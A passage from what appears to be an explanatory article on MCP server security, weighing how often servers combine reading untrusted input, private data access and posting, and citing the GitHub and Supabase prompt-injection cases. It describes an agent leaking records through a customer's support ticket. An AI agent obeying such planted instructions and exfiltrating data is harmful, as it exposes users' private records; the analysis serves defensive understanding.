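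The cases can't correct the census either. Researchers picked GitHub and Supabase because they had the full combination, so they shouldn't be added to the two servers the census found with it. The cases do suggest that large, official servers for a single service deserve a separate count. A company that wants customers to do everything through its server has a reason to include reading, searching and posting. Stein found that servers published by registered companies make up less than 5% of all tools but receive 45 million of the 78 million downloads. If the combination is more common among these servers than among hobby projects, a count that weights every server equally understates how many people use a server that has it.

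Reports of real victims would be better evidence of frequency. Supabase says no customer has reported a leak through MCP, and the GitHub attack took place in a demonstration account. That is mildly reassuring, but a victim may not notice a leak. The developer who asked for the latest support tickets would still get his list, and the stolen records would be in a customer's ticket that he has little reason to reopen.
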